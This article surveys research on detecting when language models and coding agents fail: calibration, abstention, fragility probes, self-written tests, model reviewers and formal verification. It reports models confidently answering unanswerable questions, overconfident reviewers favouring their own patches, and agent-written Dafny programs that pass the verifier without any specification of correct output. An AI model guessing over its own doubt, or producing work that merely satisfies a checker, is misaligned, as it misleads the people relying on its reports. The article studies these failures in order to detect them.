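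Agreement between answers is still somewhat informative off-distribution. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses it to estimate confidence, and tests the method on mathematics problems in languages other than those used to set it up. The calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for estimates based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The method's statistical guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same distribution as those used to set it up.

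### Declining to answer

A model that recognises its own uncertainty can decline the task, which turns a silent failure into a loud one. Training on final answers gives it no reason to. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than declining. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p-(1-p)c$ on average, so the model should guess only if

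$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a model should answer only when its probability of being correct, $p$, is above 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point, or above 80% if it loses 4. To do this, the model has to estimate $p$ accurately. A model that is overconfident on unfamiliar tasks will keep guessing on them, even after it has learned to decline at the right threshold on familiar tasks.

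*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models trained to reason were worse at declining unanswerable questions than the ordinary versions they came from, including in the fields the reasoning training covered. Their reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but they then gave a definite answer. A prompt that described when not to answer helped both kinds of model.

Over a year later, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions and still found the same gap. The reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. In an experiment on small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, training that rewards shorter reasoning made the models better at declining to answer.

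*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a probe trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics questions. The probe reads the model's internal states during reasoning, and the system intervenes if the probe's output suggests that the question is unanswerable.

The strongest models of late 2026 show that reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on refuted statements, it never claimed to have proved one. Several other current models did much worse on newer tests of this kind, so users can't assume that a recent model that is good at mathematics will admit failure.

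### Predicting which answers are fragile

Entrants in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge have to predict which correct answers are fragile, which is harder than spotting wrong answers. Štefánik and colleagues provided two simple methods as a starting point and tested them on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A probe of the model's internal state at the end of the problem text, before it had written anything, was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used signs of uncertainty during the chain of thought was right 69% of the time.

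The first figure is probably too high because it comes from the model's best-scoring layer. Ishraq and colleagues found that the average layer scored 50.1%. If 37 people guess a series of coin tosses, the best of them will usually beat 50%. When Ishraq and colleagues chose the layer using separate data, the probe's accuracy was 55.2%.

#### A method without robustness labels

Few labelled examples exist, so in November 2026 Ishraq and colleagues published a method that doesn't train on any. They noticed that whenever two models were labelled on the same problem, the labels agreed. Fragility therefore seemed to depend mostly on the problem, and they guessed that harder problems would produce more fragile answers.

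Qwen3.5-4B worked through 497 other olympiad problems twice each, and the length of its reasoning served as a measure of difficulty. Probes were then trained to predict that length from each model's internal states as it read the problem. On a new problem, the method averages the predictions from all layers and classifies the answer as robust if the predicted length is below a threshold.

| Method | Labelled cases (34) | Hidden cases, small models (14) | Hidden cases, main track (21) |
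|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prediction per model | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Length of the problem text | 24 | not tested | 12 |
| Difficulty probe | 28 | 10 | 14 |

Ishraq and colleagues used the labelled cases to decide that easier meant more robust, so the strong result on those same cases may overstate how well the method works. The hidden cases are a fairer test, but there are very few of them. Random guessing would get at least 10 of 14 right about 9% of the time, and at least 14 of 21 about as often. The method could not use a probe on 11 of the 21 main-track cases because the model, gpt-oss-120b, was too large to load.

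The rule also reversed on problems from MATH. A robust answer had an 88% chance of belonging to an easier problem than a fragile one in the labelled olympiad cases, but only a 35% chance in MATH. This is probably because most MATH labels depended on whether someone had moved the problem to a new setting, which had happened to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. The detector relied on a pattern that held in one collection but not the other, the same weakness it was meant to find in the models.

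Another candidate did even worse. It was the best of twelve statistics on the available data but got 4 of the 14 hidden cases right.

The difficulty probe also receives only the original problem, so it has no direct information about whether the model would detect an added contradiction. Many of the competition's labels depend on whether the model detects the contradiction.

Štefánik and colleagues set the entry deadline for 25 October 2026 and the workshop for 11 December. No final results were public by early December.

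### Unusual effort as a warning

Most users of commercial agents can't inspect the model's internal states, but they can see what the agent does. Agents took far more actions in Chen and colleagues' disguised repositories than in the familiar originals, so an unusually long search might indicate unfamiliar code.

An experiment in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests that the length of a run alone can help detect failure. A run can be scored by multiplying the agent's stated confidence at every step. In the experiment, random numbers between 0 and 1 replaced these values. The product of ten such numbers averages about one in a thousand, and the product of twenty about one in a million, so the score depended mainly on the number of steps. It still identified failed runs on some benchmarks, but the effect was weaker on WebShop, a shopping simulation, and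 small on a benchmark called REAL.

But some long runs succeed. The agent that took 217 actions to fix the disguised Django project submitted the right patch. A failed run may also be short, if a familiar-looking name or pattern leads the agent straight to the wrong fix. Suppose 20 of 100 runs are unusually long and 60% of those fail, while 20% of the other 80 fail. A team that reviews only the long runs will check a fifth of the runs and catch 12 of the 28 failures. That's a good use of reviewers' time, but it misses the other 16 failures.

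*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) examines the text of the run as well as its length. A small second model measures how surprising the agent's reasoning and actions are, and a formula converts this into the probability that the next action will work. Withholding actions that seemed unlikely to work lowered the rate of execution errors by 6 to 8 percentage points, and some of the gain carried over to a benchmark from outside the training distribution. But execution errors are visible when they happen, and the experiment doesn't show that the method would catch a patch that runs without errors and does the wrong thing.

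### Tests the agent writes for itself

Suppose an agent is asked to give a discount on orders "over 10 items" and takes this to include orders of exactly 10. It will write the condition that way, and it will also write a test that an order of 10 gets the discount. The test would catch a typing mistake in the condition, but it passes here because it contains the same misreading as the code.

This matters more on unfamiliar work, where misreadings may make up a larger share of the mistakes. In the next table, the agent's own tests catch 90% of the slips and none of the misreadings.

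| | Right | Slips | Misreadings | Wrong answers that pass | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar work | 80 | 12 | 8 | 9.2 | 10% |
| Unfamiliar work | 50 | 15 | 35 | 36.5 | 42% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how $p$ and $\varepsilon$ can get worse together. The tests accept 46% of wrong answers in the first row and 73% in the second, although they catch slips equally well in both.

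Tests from another source are safer. The strengthened test suites for SWE-bench caught many errors because the people who wrote them could consult the gold patch, a reference solution that doesn't exist yet when an agent does new work. *Property-based testing* needs no reference solution. The tester states a general rule, such as that decompressing a compressed file must give back the original, and a program checks it on many generated inputs. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer such rules for existing Python packages (*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*). The agent found real bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which people have used and tested for many years. People had to validate the findings by hand, since a test can also fail because the agent inferred a rule the software was never supposed to follow.

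### Review by another model

A reviewer can make the same mistake as the author, especially if it reads the finished patch and then looks for reasons to accept it. Kaddour and colleagues therefore also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a patch was correct. In a task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, an incorrect patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields to fetch. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer told to look for bugs followed the data further, found that another function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

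With these instructions, the share of wrong patches that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. At these models' success rates, over half the merged patches would still be wrong, even if the reviewers accepted every correct one. The review also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

Some of the improvement came from lowering estimates for correct and wrong patches alike. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for correct patches and 12 points for wrong ones, so it got no better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points for correct patches and 16 for wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18, which suggests that they had found some of the real faults. With 100 tasks, though, even these differences could be due to chance.

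A model from a different company isn't necessarily a stricter reviewer. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The reviewer was overconfident in every pairing of reviewer and patch author.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, regardless of how plausible the argument sounds. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a model's tendency to make things up does no harm in this setting, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The kernel applies the same rules to familiar and unfamiliar theorems, so the rate $\varepsilon$ at which it accepts invalid proofs stays practically zero however far the problem is from the training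 data.

The kernel guarantees that the statement, exactly as written, follows from the axioms, but it can't check whether the axioms are true. The Ethereum Foundation points out that Lean accepts an axiom without proof, and that a single contradictory one makes every statement provable. Proofs about SP1, a virtual machine, rest on four added axioms, one of which is that a certain communication feature is switched off. A reader has to check that the feature is actually off.

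The kernel cannot check whether the statement is the one the user had in mind, either. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. A theorem may also have conditions that nothing satisfies. For example, "Every whole number that is both even and odd is prime" can be proved without showing anything about primes, because no such number exists.

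When Anthropic had a team of agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it guarded against both problems. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison program confirmed that the theorem matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. A new result has no such reference, so a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to read the statement.

### Programs that pass a verifier

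To prove a program correct, someone first has to write a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program should do. If an agent writes it, the specification can contain the agent's misunderstanding of the task. In one case from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified programming, a model had to state which inputs a function must handle. It required a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct items in a list, when k could also equal that number. A proof based on that specification would not cover the case where they are equal.

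The specification may also be missing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model was Claude Opus 4.7, and the tasks came from a benchmark of simple programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no condition that the result had to meet. For those programs, the verifier had proved other properties, such as that the program always finishes, but not that the output was right.

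Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a condition that referred to the separate specification file. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that this is a rough measure, because a program can state a good condition without referring to that file. But the 94.7% figure doesn't depend on how the files are organised.

A specification can also be too weak. In one example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A function that always returns 0 has a valid proof that it meets this specification, even though the correct answer for the list [5, 3, 7] is 7.

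Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 14.8% failed on a harder set. Wrong specifications probably caused many of these failures, though faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some. Only 7.8% of all attempts on the harder set succeeded from start to finish, so most failures there were probably visible ones, in which the system never produced a verified program.

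#### Parts without a proof

A proof covers only the code it is about. The kirancodes blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* examines lean-zip, a compression program that ten agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. Claude then spent a night trying to break the program with over 105 million generated inputs.

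It found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code. It did find a way to crash the archive reader, which had no proofs, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program depends on. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger either one.

The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it would hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged. Other proofs in lean-zip cover more of the compression method, but a user who read only this theorem could not rule out such a program.

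### The verification of 123 software libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned 239 of these tests into formal statements about every possible input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude then had to prove that each test program would always exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

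The statements are about the compiled machine code, so a compiler mistake can't undermine them. They assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory, and a simplified model of Linux. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat. Claude fixed such bugs before completing the proofs, so some results apply to the repaired code.

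Claude didn't have to guess what each library was for, because "never crashes" means the same for an image decoder as for an XML reader, and the fuzz tests already showed where to start. This avoids much of the risk of misreading a specification, but it also limits what the proofs establish. A compression library that always produced an empty file would never crash, and it could pass unless one of its internal checks compared the output with the original. The proofs rule out crashes, which are easy to notice, and memory errors, which can be silent and dangerous, but they don't generally rule out a wrong result from a program that exits normally.

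OpenNET also describes a proof of the stronger kind, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib compression follows the published standard, RFC 1950. The standard defines the correct output and long predates any agent's work on the code. Most requests to coding agents have no such document. When a developer at Meta writes that a search filter "is not working properly", somebody has to decide what it should return before anyone can prove that the filter is correct.
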